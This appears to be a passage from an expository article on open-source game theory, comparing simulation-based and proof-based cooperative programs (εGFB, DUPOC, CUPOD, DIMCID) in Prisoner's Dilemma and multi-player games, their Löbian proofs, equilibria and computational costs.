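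More simulations would provide the information, but then the program might never stop. Cooper and colleagues work out what happens when each program runs two others with probability 1 − ε. Let h be the probability that such a program eventually gives an answer. It does so if the coin stops it at once or if both of its simulations give an answer:

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

For ε below 1/2, the program finishes with probability h = ε/(1 − ε), the smaller solution of this equation. With ε = 0.1, it finishes only one time in nine. Whenever programs run more than one simulation each on average, they may never finish. For the same reason, a program in a three-player game cannot simulate both opponents at once.

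### Finding one's place in a random sequence

Cooper and colleagues remove this obstacle by making all the simulations end together. Each program receives the other programs' code and an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its choices depend on those numbers. In the simpler version, all programs receive the same sequence.

A program first finds the earliest number in the sequence that is below ε. That number's position is the program's time step in an imaginary repeated game. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.81. The third number is the first below 0.1, so the program is on step 3 and needs the outcomes of steps 1 and 2.

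1. It drops the first two numbers and runs every program, including itself, on the sequence 0.04, 0.81 and so on. Each program finds a number below 0.1 at once, concludes that it is on step 1 and plays its opening move.
2. It drops only the first number and runs every program on 0.35, 0.04, 0.81 and so on. Each program concludes that it is on step 2, reconstructs step 1 in the same way and replies to it.
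3. It now has the moves of all players on both steps, and plays whatever its strategy prescribes after that history.

A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, because it cannot check whether numbers are missing from the front of its sequence. Players in a repeated game of uncertain length likewise never know whether they are in the last round. The simulations eventually stop, even if the programs use different values of ε, because each program runs the others only on earlier steps, and programs on step 1 run nothing. The simulations still branch, but many are duplicates, so a program can store and reuse their results.

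A program of this kind can carry out grim trigger or win-stay, lose-switch, and it can also detect deviations that a single simulation cannot reveal. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a player who has 3 dollars and may keep them or send them to a second player. Sending doubles the money, and the second player then returns either 2 or 4 dollars. Suppose the two have agreed that the second player will return 4 about half the time. If the first player runs one simulation and the second player returns 2, the first player cannot tell whether the second is being greedy or following the agreement. With a full history, the two can agree on a fixed pattern over the time steps, and the first player can see any departure from it. Unlike the earlier π-bots, these programs have an equilibrium in which the first player sends the money and the second mixes.

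Programs may also have private random numbers that nobody else sees. If a program used them to choose its move, its simulated move could differ from its real one. When a simulated program reads its private numbers, the algorithm replaces its move with a marker, which a strategy can punish as if it were a defection. No algorithm can decide in general whether private numbers affect a program's output, but a simulator can easily detect when the program reads them.

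### The first offender and the punisher

In games with more than two players, a retaliator has to identify which player to punish. In Cooper and colleagues' three-player example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to each of the three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can cooperate, which changes nothing, or punish one of the others by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other one. Punishing doesn't change player 1's own payoff. The table shows what player 2 earns.

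| Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 3 | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6 |
| Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | 11 |
| Defects | Punishes player 2 | Cooperates | 8 |
| Defects | Cooperates | Defects | 8 |
| Defects | Punishes player 2 | Defects | 5 |
| Defects | Punishes player 3 | Defects | 11 |

By defecting, player 2 gains 5. Each of the two possible punishments takes away 3, so neither is enough alone and both together are.

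Suppose that player 1 uses a program that simulates one opponent, chosen at random, and that the simulation shows player 3 defecting. Player 3 may be the offender, or player 3's program may have run player 2's program, found a defection and defected as a punishment. Player 1 can't tell which from a single simulated move. If player 1 mistakes the punisher for the offender, the 3 taken from player 3 goes to player 2, who ends up with 11, as if nobody had punished anyone.

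Adjusting the probabilities does not help. Suppose player 1 punishes whichever player it saw defecting. To deter player 2, the probability that player 1 simulates player 2 must exceed the probability that it simulates player 3 by at least 2/3. To deter player 3, the reverse must hold. Cooper and colleagues show that the other punishment rules fail too.

In some games, a program can punish the first defector without knowing who it was. Cooper and colleagues also consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 and each defector keeps 2. If every program simulates one of the others at random and copies its move, full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. Defecting in this game hurts both other players, so it punishes whichever of them defected first.

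With a history of moves, the first example becomes easy. Player 1 cooperates as long as nobody has defected and afterwards punishes whoever defected first. Players 2 and 3 cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. In the repeated game, player 2's first defection earns 11 instead of 6, a gain of 5. On every later step player 2 earns 5 instead of 6, a loss of 1. There are (1 − ε)/ε later steps on average. If ε is below 1/6, that is more than 5 steps, so player 2 loses more than it gains by defecting.

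This solution works even when the programs have only private random numbers. Each program then passes its own sequence to the programs it simulates, so the history it reconstructs may differ from the others'. If player 2 defects with probability q, players 1 and 3 each detect this with probability at least q(1 − ε), independently of each other. Player 2 gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), which again gives a bound of 1/6 on ε. Because the game is additive, each punishment takes away 3 regardless of what the other punisher does, so the two don't have to happen together.

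### Punishers without shared randomness

Private randomness is a problem when a punishment works only if two players carry it out at the same time. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, he gets 14 and they get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does. If only one hires a lawyer, a defector still gets 14, so the other two must both hire lawyers to punish him.

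With a shared random sequence, pirates 2 and 3 reconstruct the same history and hire their lawyers in the same cases. If both hire them on every step after a first defection, pirate 1 gains 4 once and loses 1 on every later step, so any ε below 1/5 deters the defection.

Now suppose each pirate has a private sequence. Pirate 1 submits a program that finds the first number below ε and defects if the number after it is below q. Programs that drop numbers from the front of a sequence never drop that first number below ε, so the simulated pirate 1 defects either on every step of a history or on none. Pirates 2 and 3 therefore learn no more from a longer history than from a single step, and each sees a defection with probability at most q. Pirate 1's real move depends on another sequence.

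If pirate 1 defects rarely, with q = 0.1, each of the others hires a lawyer 10% of the time, but both do so only 1% of the time, so pirate 1 almost always gets 14 when defecting. The other possible punishment is for pirates 2 and 3 to defect when they see a defection. This deters a rare defector, because the punishment usually comes while pirate 1 is cooperating, and pirate 1 then gets nothing. It doesn't deter a frequent defector, because pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting even if the others defect too. The table gives pirate 1's average payoff if pirates 2 and 3 each see a defection with the full probability q.

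| Pirate 1 defects with probability | The others hire lawyers | The others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

At q = 0.75, pirate 1 earns more than 10 under either punishment, and Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two does no better, so these programs cannot sustain full cooperation.

Cleverer ways of simulating don't solve the problem either. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that learn about the others only by running them, except those that punish by never giving an answer. Each such program has a time step, the depth of its nested simulations, and can detect another program's deviation only if it is on a later step than the one where the deviation begins. Let t be the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from step t onwards. To deter this,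 pirate 2 must reach step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect from step t + 1 onwards, and to deter that, pirate 1 would have to reach step t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

With shared randomness, the folk theorem holds for simulating programs, meaning they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their threat point. With only private randomness it fails in general, but Cooper and colleagues prove that it still holds for additive games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

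Players without a common source of random numbers may be able to create one. Each player writes a random string of bits into their program, and the programs combine the strings into a single seed, which they use to generate a shared random sequence. If the other players choose their strings uniformly at random, no player can influence the distribution of the seed. But a finite seed allows only finitely many sequences, so there is a last possible time step, and a program that could detect that step could safely defect on it. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds this would take too much computation to exploit, but they leave the question open.

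Punishers that search for proofs do not need shared random numbers, because a proof search involves no chance. Suppose pirates 2 and 3 submit programs that hire a lawyer unless they find a proof that the other two programs always cooperate. If both use the same proof system and the same budget, their searches for a proof about pirate 1 check the same strings and get the same result. The modal agents of Barasz and colleagues are also deterministic. If pirate 1's program defects with probability 0.1, the statement that it always cooperates is false, so neither search finds a proof and both programs hire a lawyer every time. Pirate 1 then earns 9 instead of 10.39.

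The two budgets don't have to be equal for this, since a sound system has no proof of a false statement at any length. The budgets matter only if pirate 1 cooperates. If pirate 3's budget is then too small for the proof it needs, pirate 3 hires a lawyer. Pirate 2's program cannot prove that both of the others cooperate, because pirate 3 does not, so pirate 2 hires a lawyer too and all three get 9.

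## What happens when a program punishes only on proof of defection

DUPOC puts the burden of proof on its opponent and defects against anyone whose cooperation it cannot prove. The opposite rule looks fairer: cooperate by default, and punish only proven offenders. Critch and colleagues call the program that does this CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
CUPOD(k), given the opponent's code:
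    go through all proofs of up to k symbols
    if one of them proves "the opponent defects against CUPOD(k)":
        defect
    else:
        cooperate
```

CUPOD never exploits an opponent, because it defects only after finding a proof that the opponent defects, and its proof system is sound. It therefore cooperates with an unconditional cooperator at every proof budget k, while DUPOC does so only when k is large enough. Against an unconditional defector, CUPOD defects if k is large enough for it to find the proof; otherwise it cooperates and the defector earns 4.

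DUPOC reaches mutual cooperation more easily than CUPOD, though Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect the reverse because CUPOD seems nicer.

### Two copies of CUPOD

Each copy defects only if it finds a proof that the other copy defects. Here too, people usually guess that proofs about proofs would nest without end, so both searches would fail and both copies would cooperate by default.

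The bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that this guess is wrong. Let p[k] be the statement "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)".

1. ⊢ □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k, because CUPOD(k) defects if it finds such a proof.
2. ⊢ p[k] for every k above some threshold, by the theorem.
3. The proof fits into the budget, both copies find it, and both defect.

This is the argument for DUPOC's cooperation with "cooperates" changed to "defects". Each copy earns 1 instead of 3.

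A larger proof budget k makes the outcome worse for two copies of CUPOD(k). They cooperate if k is too small for any proof about CUPOD(k), and defect above the threshold. Critch and colleagues apply this result to institutions, whose rules and records can serve as source code. Two organizations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, and that cooperation can collapse once they become more transparent to each other. Critch and colleagues therefore advise an institution that is about to reveal its inner workings to move from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies first. The theorem covers only programs that search for proofs, so this advice rests on an analogy.

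Two copies of CUPOD are not in program equilibrium either. A player who replaces one of them with an unconditional cooperator earns 3 instead of 1, because the remaining CUPOD cooperates with it.

In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld explained that the logic does not depend on which action is good. "Cooperate" and "defect" are only labels and could be replaced with A and B. A program that plays A if it can prove that its opponent plays A, and B otherwise, will play A against a copy of itself, whether A stands for cooperation or defection. Filan compared this to choosing between a good and a bad self-fulfilling prophecy.

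### DUPOC against CUPOD

If there is no limit on proof length, the stage method of Barasz and colleagues determines the outcomes of CUPOD's matches. At stage 0, every statement counts as provable, so CUPOD defects and DUPOC cooperates. At each later stage, CUPOD defects only if its opponent defected at all earlier stages.

| Opponent of CUPOD | Program | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
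| Always cooperates | CUPOD | D | C | C | C |
| | Opponent | C | C | C | C |
| Always defects | CUPOD | D | D | D | D |
| | Opponent | D | D | D | D |
| Another CUPOD | CUPOD | D | D | D | D |
| | Opponent | D | D | D | D |
| DUPOC | CUPOD | D | C | C | C |
| | Opponent | C | D | D | D |

Against DUPOC, CUPOD cooperates while DUPOC defects. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that the same happens with large finite budgets, but they could not prove it. Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly because neither program's action is a self-fulfilling prophecy. A symmetry argument may also fail, because exchanging the letters C and D turns DUPOC's code into CUPOD's but doesn't change the proof checker. If the system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a short proof about 0 may have no equally short counterpart about 1.

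Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 by building a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. The axiom about its two action symbols does not specify which of them equals 0 and which equals 1, and the system contains this axiom in both orders. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any proof and exchange the two action symbols throughout. The axioms of Peano arithmetic don't contain these symbols, the extra axiom turns into its other version, and the logical steps remain valid. The result is a proof of the exchanged statement, and it has the same length.
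2. DUPOC(k) looks for a proof of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". Exchanging the actions turns this into "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", which is what CUPOD(k) looks for.
3. So the two searches either both succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeed, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. If both fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.
5. Success would mean that DUPOC had proved a false statement, since CUPOD would be defecting. Soundness rules this out, so both searches fail.

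Step 2 takes some care because a statement of arithmetic refers to a program by a number, and exchanging the action symbols doesn't change a number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore assign the same code number to a program and its mirror image. Each program's name is a formula that fills the action symbols into this code, in one order or the other. Exchanging the symbols then turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k).

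Whenever both programs have the same k, DUPOC earns 4 and CUPOD earns 0. CUPOD fails to punish DUPOC, even though DUPOC does defect and a larger k gives both programs more room to search.

### A conditional that proves itself

Critch and colleagues also proposed DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection". It searches for a proof that if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects, and it cooperates unless it finds one. It is meant to defect only against opponents that would take advantage of cooperation. In one of their exercises, DIMCID faces an unconditional cooperator, and their answer is that both cooperate.

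Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough for that opponent. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". In logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" means the same as "p or q".

1. ⊢ p ↔ □(p or q), by the definition of DIMCID.
2. ⊢ □p → □(p or q), because a proof of p is easy to extend to a proof of "p or q".
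3. ⊢ □p → p, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ p, by Löb's theorem.

The argument does not depend on the opponent's action q. The conditional is true if DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does. DIMCID therefore earns 4 from an unconditional cooperator, which CUPOD would never do. The 2022 answer is natural if one instead reads the conditional as a prediction of how the opponent would react to cooperation, because an unconditional cooperator would never react by defecting. The theorem also settles an open problem about DUPOC and DIMCID by showing that both defect.

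CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent cooperates", avoids this problem. A proof that CIMCIC defects would likewise prove this conditional, because its premise would be false. But if CIMCIC found this proof of the conditional, it would cooperate, contradicting the proof that it defects. So a sound system has no proof of CIMCIC's defection short enough for CIMCIC to use.

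In the interview, Filan came up with a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I defect, the opponent defects". It cooperates with a copy of itself, because both halves of the conditional then mean the same thing. Oesterheld noticed that it also cooperates with a program that always defects, because the "then" part is true either way. Two copies are therefore not in equilibrium.

### Simulation that starts from defection

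In a simulating program, the grounding action is the one that fulfils itself. Oesterheld's εGFB, like tit for tat, starts by cooperating. Suppose that its grounding line told it to defect instead:

```
with probability ε:
    defect
otherwise:
    run the opponent's code with this program as its opponent
    play whatever move comes out
```

When two copies meet, the innermost program in the chain defects and all the others copy that move, so both players always defect, however small ε is.

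The threat itself is just as strong as before. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, this program cooperates with probability (1 − ε)q, and the opponent earns

3(1 − ε)q + (1 − q) = 1 + q(2 − 3ε)

This grows with q at the same rate as the opponent's payoff against εGFB, so the opponent still does best by always cooperating if ε is below 2/3. Two copies do badly against each other because each would copy the other's cooperation, but neither cooperates first. The table gives the average payoffs for ε = 0.1, with the simulating program's payoff first.

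| Opponent | Grounded in cooperation | Grounded in defection |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the program | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Always defects | 0.9, 1.3 | 1, 1 |
| Always cooperates | 3, 3 | 3.1, 2.7 |

A simulating program starts from a single action and copies its opponent from there. If it starts from defection, it never earns less than its opponent. εGFB starts from cooperation, so it loses a little to every defector but cooperates with its copies. DUPOC avoids this choice by looking for a proof that its opponent cooperates and defecting if it finds none, so it can cooperate with a copy and still defect against every defector.

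If one player's program starts from cooperation and the other's from defection, the last program in the chain decides the outcome. With ε = 0.1 for both, the program that starts from cooperation cooperates 53% of the time and earns 1.89. The other cooperates 47% of the time and earns 2.11. By contrast, DUPOC exploits CUPOD completely, defecting while CUPOD cooperates.

### Eight programs in one population

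The eight-program study by Duclaux and colleagues tested the two defaults in wider company. Their library contains DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and four programs that run the opponent against fixed test programs:

- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against the unconditional cooperator and copies the result.
- DBot runs the opponent against the unconditional defector and plays the opposite of the result.
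- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both the unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with the unconditional defector. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with either the unconditional cooperator or a program that copies its opponent.

Running the proof searches would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what each pair of programs does at a large common budget. They wrote some proofs by hand, a language-model agent produced others, and Lean checked them all. The results of DUPOC against DBot and EBot depend on an unsolved problem about proof lengths, and they assume in their main analysis that DUPOC's search fails in those two cases.

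In the payoffs used here, DUPOC and CUPOD earn the following:

| Opponent | DUPOC earns | CUPOD earns |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1 |
| TitForTatBot | 3 | 3 |
| DBot | 4 | 3 |
| OBot | 1 | 1 |
| EBot | 4 | 3 |
| DUPOC | 3 | 0 |
| CUPOD | 4 | 1 |

CUPOD never does better than DUPOC. Even if DUPOC's searches against DBot and EBot succeed, its payoffs against them fall from 4 to 3, the same as CUPOD's.

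When the players may randomize over the eight programs, the game has 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can mix all the others. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 2.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the fully cooperative group, each player uses one of four strategies, and any pairing of them is an equilibrium:

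- DUPOC alone.
- DUPOC with probability 1/3 and the unconditional cooperator with 2/3.
- DUPOC with probability 1/3 and TitForTatBot with 2/3.
- DUPOC with probability 1/9, TitForTatBot with 2/9 and the unconditional cooperator with 2/3.

DUPOC deters exploiters. If a player submits DUPOC with probability d and otherwise an unconditional cooperator, a defector earns 4 − 3d on average, which exceeds 3 unless d is at least 1/3. TitForTatBot can partly replace DUPOC because it also punishes unconditional defectors. But it tests how the opponent treats the unconditional cooperator, so OBot passes the test and then defects against TitForTatBot. Some DUPOC is therefore always necessary, and its minimum probability is 1/9. CUPOD appears in none of the 21 equilibria.

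Full defection is also an equilibrium. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 random starting populations with replicator dynamics, in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived with both TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator in 955 runs, with only TitForTatBot in 30, with only the unconditional cooperator in 7, and alone in 8. Its final share of the population was never below 15%.

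Removing CUPOD from the library did not change the three groups of equilibria, and every population still reached full cooperation. Adding two programs that cooperate with everybody except one named target lowered the share of populations reaching full cooperation to 97.5%. One of these programs defects only against DUPOC, so unconditional defectors earn 4 from it while DUPOC earns 1. Once DUPOC is rare among defectors, it gains only when it meets another DUPOC, and it recovers very slowly. When CIMCIC and its mirror image were added as well, all populations cooperated again. If the two unproved searches in the original library succeed, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

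These conditions suit DUPOC because all the programs are short, they share one large budget, and searching carries no penalty. In the main analysis, DUPOC defects against three programs that cooperate with it (DBot, EBot and CUPOD) because it finds no proof that they will. A population with long or messy programs could contain many more cooperators that DUPOC defects against for this reason.

### When a lenient default pays

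Such opponents are the best argument for CUPOD. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols, and each one proves a single statement about particular programs. So DUPOC(k) can cooperate with only finitely many opponents, and it defects against every program beyond a certain length, however well that program behaves. Critch and colleagues see it as a merit that DUPOC does not reward "spaghetti code", because this gives players a reason to write programs that others can analyse. But this incentive does not help a player who cannot simplify their program.

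For the same reason, CUPOD(k) can punish only finitely many programs, so a player can always defect against it safely by making their own program long enough.

When the proof search fails and the opponent's action is fixed, the retaliator always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator it cannot analyse, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector it cannot analyse. When DUPOC mistakenly defects against a cooperator, the opponent loses 3. Leniency benefits the retaliator's player only when the opponent's action depends on the retaliator's.

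One example is an εGFB whose code is too complex for DUPOC to analyse. DUPOC defects, εGFB usually copies the defection, and DUPOC averages 1.3 when ε = 0.1. CUPOD finds no proof of defection, so it cooperates, εGFB copies the cooperation, and both earn 3. If a share r of the unanalysable opponents are like this and the rest defect, DUPOC averages 1 + 0.3r and CUPOD averages 3r, so CUPOD does better when r is above about 37%.

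That share will change if players choose their programs knowing they will face CUPOD. An unanalysable defector earns 4 against it and an εGFB earns only 3, so players have a reason to switch to the defector. Against DUPOC, an unanalysable defector earns 1, while a cooperator whose code DUPOC can analyse earns 3.

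## The cost of searching for proofs and of running simulations

A retaliator has to finish its test before its player needs an answer, or else act without a result. A proof search and a chain of simulations both end eventually, but they take very different amounts of time.

### Trying every proof

As written, DUPOC goes through all strings of up to k symbols. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 20^k strings of length k, so each extra symbol in the budget multiplies the work by about 20. A computer that checks a billion strings per second needs about three hours for all strings of up to 10 symbols, 50 days for 12 symbols and 1,100 years for 15. In the example of Critch and colleagues, ten characters were too few to prove anything about even an unconditional defector. A smarter search would write down only valid proofs, but their number also grows exponentially, because each new line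 can apply a rule to any earlier line.

DUPOC takes the most time when it punishes. A search can stop when it finds a proof, but a failed search has to go through every string, so defecting against a defector takes the full time. CUPOD takes the full time when it cooperates.

Nobody knows how large a budget k DUPOC needs to cooperate with its copy. The bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees only that some sufficient k exists. At three points, Critch's proof in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) compares a slowly growing quantity, such as a constant times log k, with a faster-growing one, and continues only with values of k for which the faster-growing one is larger. The proof gives no number for k because the constants stand for the lengths of general proofs that Critch sketches but does not write out symbol by symbol.

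Duclaux and colleagues proved a degree-16 bound for checking proofs internally. With this bound, the argument needs k to exceed roughly the sixteenth power of log k. Even if every constant were 1, this would hold for all larger k only once k passed about 3.5 × 10³², using base-2 logarithms. The bound is worst-case, and the shortest proof may be much shorter, but a theorem with this bound guarantees nothing for any k small enough that a computer could store a proof of that length.

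A fixed budget limits how long the opponent's code can be, so Critch considers programs whose budget is k plus an amount that grows with the length ℓ of that code. If the work of checking proofs internally grows only in proportion to their length, an extra budget of slightly more than 6ℓ² meets his conditions. An opponent of 1,000 characters then adds about 6 million characters to the budget, and each added character multiplies the work of a blind search.

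For these reasons, Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens when their programs play each other, without running a proof search. In their model, a program plays an action if some amount of computing "fuel" produces it, so running time never affects a payoff. The 159,000 lines of Lean took about two months. The outcomes hold for every sufficiently large k, which leaves open what the programs would do with a budget small enough to run in practice.

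### Cheaper routes to a proof

Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. Critch estimates that a checker can test a line by comparing it with the earlier lines it cites, in time proportional to their length. The opponent could therefore search for a proof and attach it to their program. The retaliator would check that proof first and search for its own only if the check failed.

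Attaching a proof in this way changes the retaliator's running time but not its action. If the attached proof is valid and fits into the budget k, the full search would also have succeeded. If it is invalid, the checker rejects it. So the results about DUPOC's actions still hold, including that it cooperates with its copy.

The players submit their programs at the same time, so they cannot write a proof about the specific retaliator they will face. A proof attached to a program must therefore be general to be useful. Critch's result on robust cooperation covers any two programs that cooperate whenever a proof within their budget shows that the opponent cooperates. A player could attach a proof that their own program has this property, which follows directly from the code of a program like DUPOC. If both budgets are large enough, the retaliator could take the remaining steps from Critch's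 theorem.

An automated prover could also do the search. Lean has become the usual target for provers based on neural networks, and a language-model agent already found many of the proofs in the library of Duclaux and colleagues. They do not have to trust the agent, because Lean checks every line. A retaliator with such a prover would be just as safe, because no opponent could defect while the retaliator cooperated, however bad the prover was.

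A prover that follows learned heuristics would endanger cooperation instead, because it may miss a proof that exists. Löb's argument relies on DUPOC finding any short enough proof of the opponent's cooperation, which an exhaustive search does by definition. Keeping the exhaustive search as a last resort restores this guarantee, because the program then acts as DUPOC does. The program is fast when the prover succeeds, but takes exponential time when the prover fails, as it must against every defector. If the player sets a deadline that cuts the exhaustive search short, the guarantee is lost again.

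A retaliator can avoid a search when its opponent belongs to certain narrow classes of programs. If the opponent's code has no loops and never runs or analyses the retaliator, the retaliator can run it once to see what it does. If the opponent is a modal agent, the stage method of Barasz and colleagues gives the outcome in a few steps, although it treats proof budgets as unlimited. These shortcuts work only if the retaliator can recognize that the opponent belongs to one of these classes, and a retaliator that defects against all other programs will punish many cooperators.

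Large neural networks fall outside every such class. The only fact DUPOC needs about a network is its answer when it reads DUPOC's text. A short proof about an ordinary program can often start from a line that specifies when to cooperate, but a network has no such line. It computes its answer by arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, and the only obvious proof writes out that arithmetic. If choosing a move takes a trillion multiplications, the proof has more than a trillion symbols and establishes nothing that running the network once would not.

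In his conversation with Oesterheld, Filan suggested reading the proof-based programs as a loose model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, and Oesterheld reads them this way too. On this reading, the exponential search would not matter much, but it is unclear whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proofs.

### How long a chain of simulations gets

εGFB runs the opponent's code whatever is in it. If the opponent is a large neural network that does not simulate anybody, εGFB runs the network at most once. The long chains arise when both programs simulate.

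Count every run in a chain between two copies, including the real one. The chain goes beyond r runs only if r coin tosses in a row lead to another simulation, which has probability (1 − ε)^r. So there is a first simulation with probability 1 − ε, a second with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. The mean number of simulations is the sum of these probabilities:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε

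With ε = 0.05, the mean chain length is 19 runs. The length varies a lot, but 59 runs are enough for 95% of chains, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

| ε | Mean number of simulations | Runs that cover 95% of chains | Chance of more than 100 runs | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 9 | practically 0 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 29 | 0.003% | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 0.6% | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 37% | 1.03 |

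A smaller ε makes the program slower but lowers a defector's payoff. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, any ε below 2/3 deters defection, so a player who worries about running time can choose 0.3. A defector then earns 1.90, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating. However, εGFB then earns only 0.7 against a defector, compared with 0.95 at ε = 0.05.

### Time limits that punish

Suppose εGFB is limited to 100 runs and defects if the chain is longer. With ε = 0.05, when two copies play each other, each defects with probability 0.95^100, about 0.6%, although neither has detected a defection. With ε = 0.01, this probability rises to 37%.

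*A failed solution to open-source game theory* uses a simple program, BudgetBot, to illustrate the problem:

```
BudgetBot, given the opponent's code:
    run the opponent's code with BudgetBot as its opponent,
        for at most one second
    if the run finishes in time:
        play whatever move comes out
    otherwise:
        defect
```

Two copies of BudgetBot always defect against each other, as Howard's capped simulators do.

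Against εGFB, the outcome depends on the speed of the computer. If one second is enough for m runs of εGFB, BudgetBot times out when m coin tosses in a row lead to another simulation, which has probability (1 − ε)^m. εGFB defects with probability (1 − ε)^(m+1), when it simulates a BudgetBot that times out and copies its defection.

With ε = 0.05 and m = 100, BudgetBot and εGFB each defect about 0.6% of the time. On a computer five times slower, m is 20, and BudgetBot defects 36% of the time and εGFB 34%. Each player then earns about 2.3 instead of 3, solely because the hardware is slower. According to the post, this can happen to any program that must reach a conclusion about its opponent within a limit, whatever method it uses.

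A retaliator that cooperates when it reaches its time limit would avoid these accidents but reward slow defectors. A player could submit a program that uses up nearly all of its own time before it defects. The retaliator would run out of time simulating it and cooperate, and the slow defector would earn 4.

A reader of the post proposed a different limit, "gas", which gives each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it can pass on to the programs it simulates. This is certain to end the chain, but the last program still has to act without a simulation. If it defects, every program above it also defects when two copies play each other. If it cooperates, an opponent that can read its own gas can exploit this. Only the real run has the full amount, so the opponent can cooperate whenever it has less and defect when it has all of it. εGFB avoids this because a simulated opponent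 gets the same input as the real one.

### Several opponents

Programs that start more than one simulation each on average may never finish, which limits how small ε can be when there are several opponents. If each program simulates n others with probability 1 − ε, it starts n(1 − ε) simulations on average, so ε must be at least 1 − 1/n, or 1/2 with two opponents. With two opponents and ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 others on average, giving about 360 runs at the tenth level of nesting and 127,000 at the twentieth.

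A large ε weakens the threat. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, a defector gains 1 and loses 1 for each of the other two players who defects in return. Suppose that each program simulates both of the others and defects if either simulation shows a defection. Each program then punishes an unconditional defector with probability 1 − ε, so deterrence requires 2(1 − ε) ≥ 1, or ε at most 1/2. But the programs are certain to finish only if ε is at least 1/2. Only ε = 1/2 satisfies both conditions, and the average running time is then infinite. Cooper and colleagues show in their appendix that this is true of any program that starts one or more simulations on average. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the problem here, but not in every game.

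Their shared-randomness algorithm always ends, but it can still be very slow. Suppose that n programs play and that the real run has T earlier steps to reconstruct. For each of those steps it runs all n programs, and each of these runs reconstructs its own earlier steps in the same way. Let c(T) be the total number of runs, including the real one:

c(0) = 1

c(T) = 1 + n × (c(0) + c(1) + … + c(T − 1))

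Reconstructing T steps with n programs takes c(T) = (n + 1)^T runs. With ε = 0.1, T is 9 on average. At T = 9, three programs need 4^9 = 262,144 runs.

The average over all T is even worse, because the number of runs grows faster with T than the probability of a long history falls. A history of T steps has probability ε(1 − ε)^T, so the mean is finite only if (n + 1)(1 − ε) is below 1. This requires ε to exceed n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 with two players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat deters only if ε is below 2/3, so the average running time is infinite for every ε that deters.

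Cooper and colleagues prove a weaker result in their appendix that is consistent with this count. They show that there are at least 2^T calls, and that the mean number of calls is infinite if at least two programs have an ε below 1/2. They needed only a lower bound. The exact count extends the infinite-mean result to larger values of ε when all the programs use the same ε.

Nearly all of these runs are repeats. With n programs and T shortened versions of the random sequence, only nT runs are distinct, or 27 in the example with three programs. The appendix gives the same figure as an upper limit. The results can be stored and reused because the same code always makes the same move when it receives the same sequence. This doesn't work for two copies of the plain εGFB, which toss fresh coins on every call.

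With storage, the mean running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε. If a strategy needs time proportional to the length of the history it reads, the bound grows as 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples it.

### Shortcuts

Filan considered the long chains of simulations between two copies of εGFB wasteful, because the copies always cooperate. The length of a Löbian proof of cooperation does not depend on a parameter like ε.

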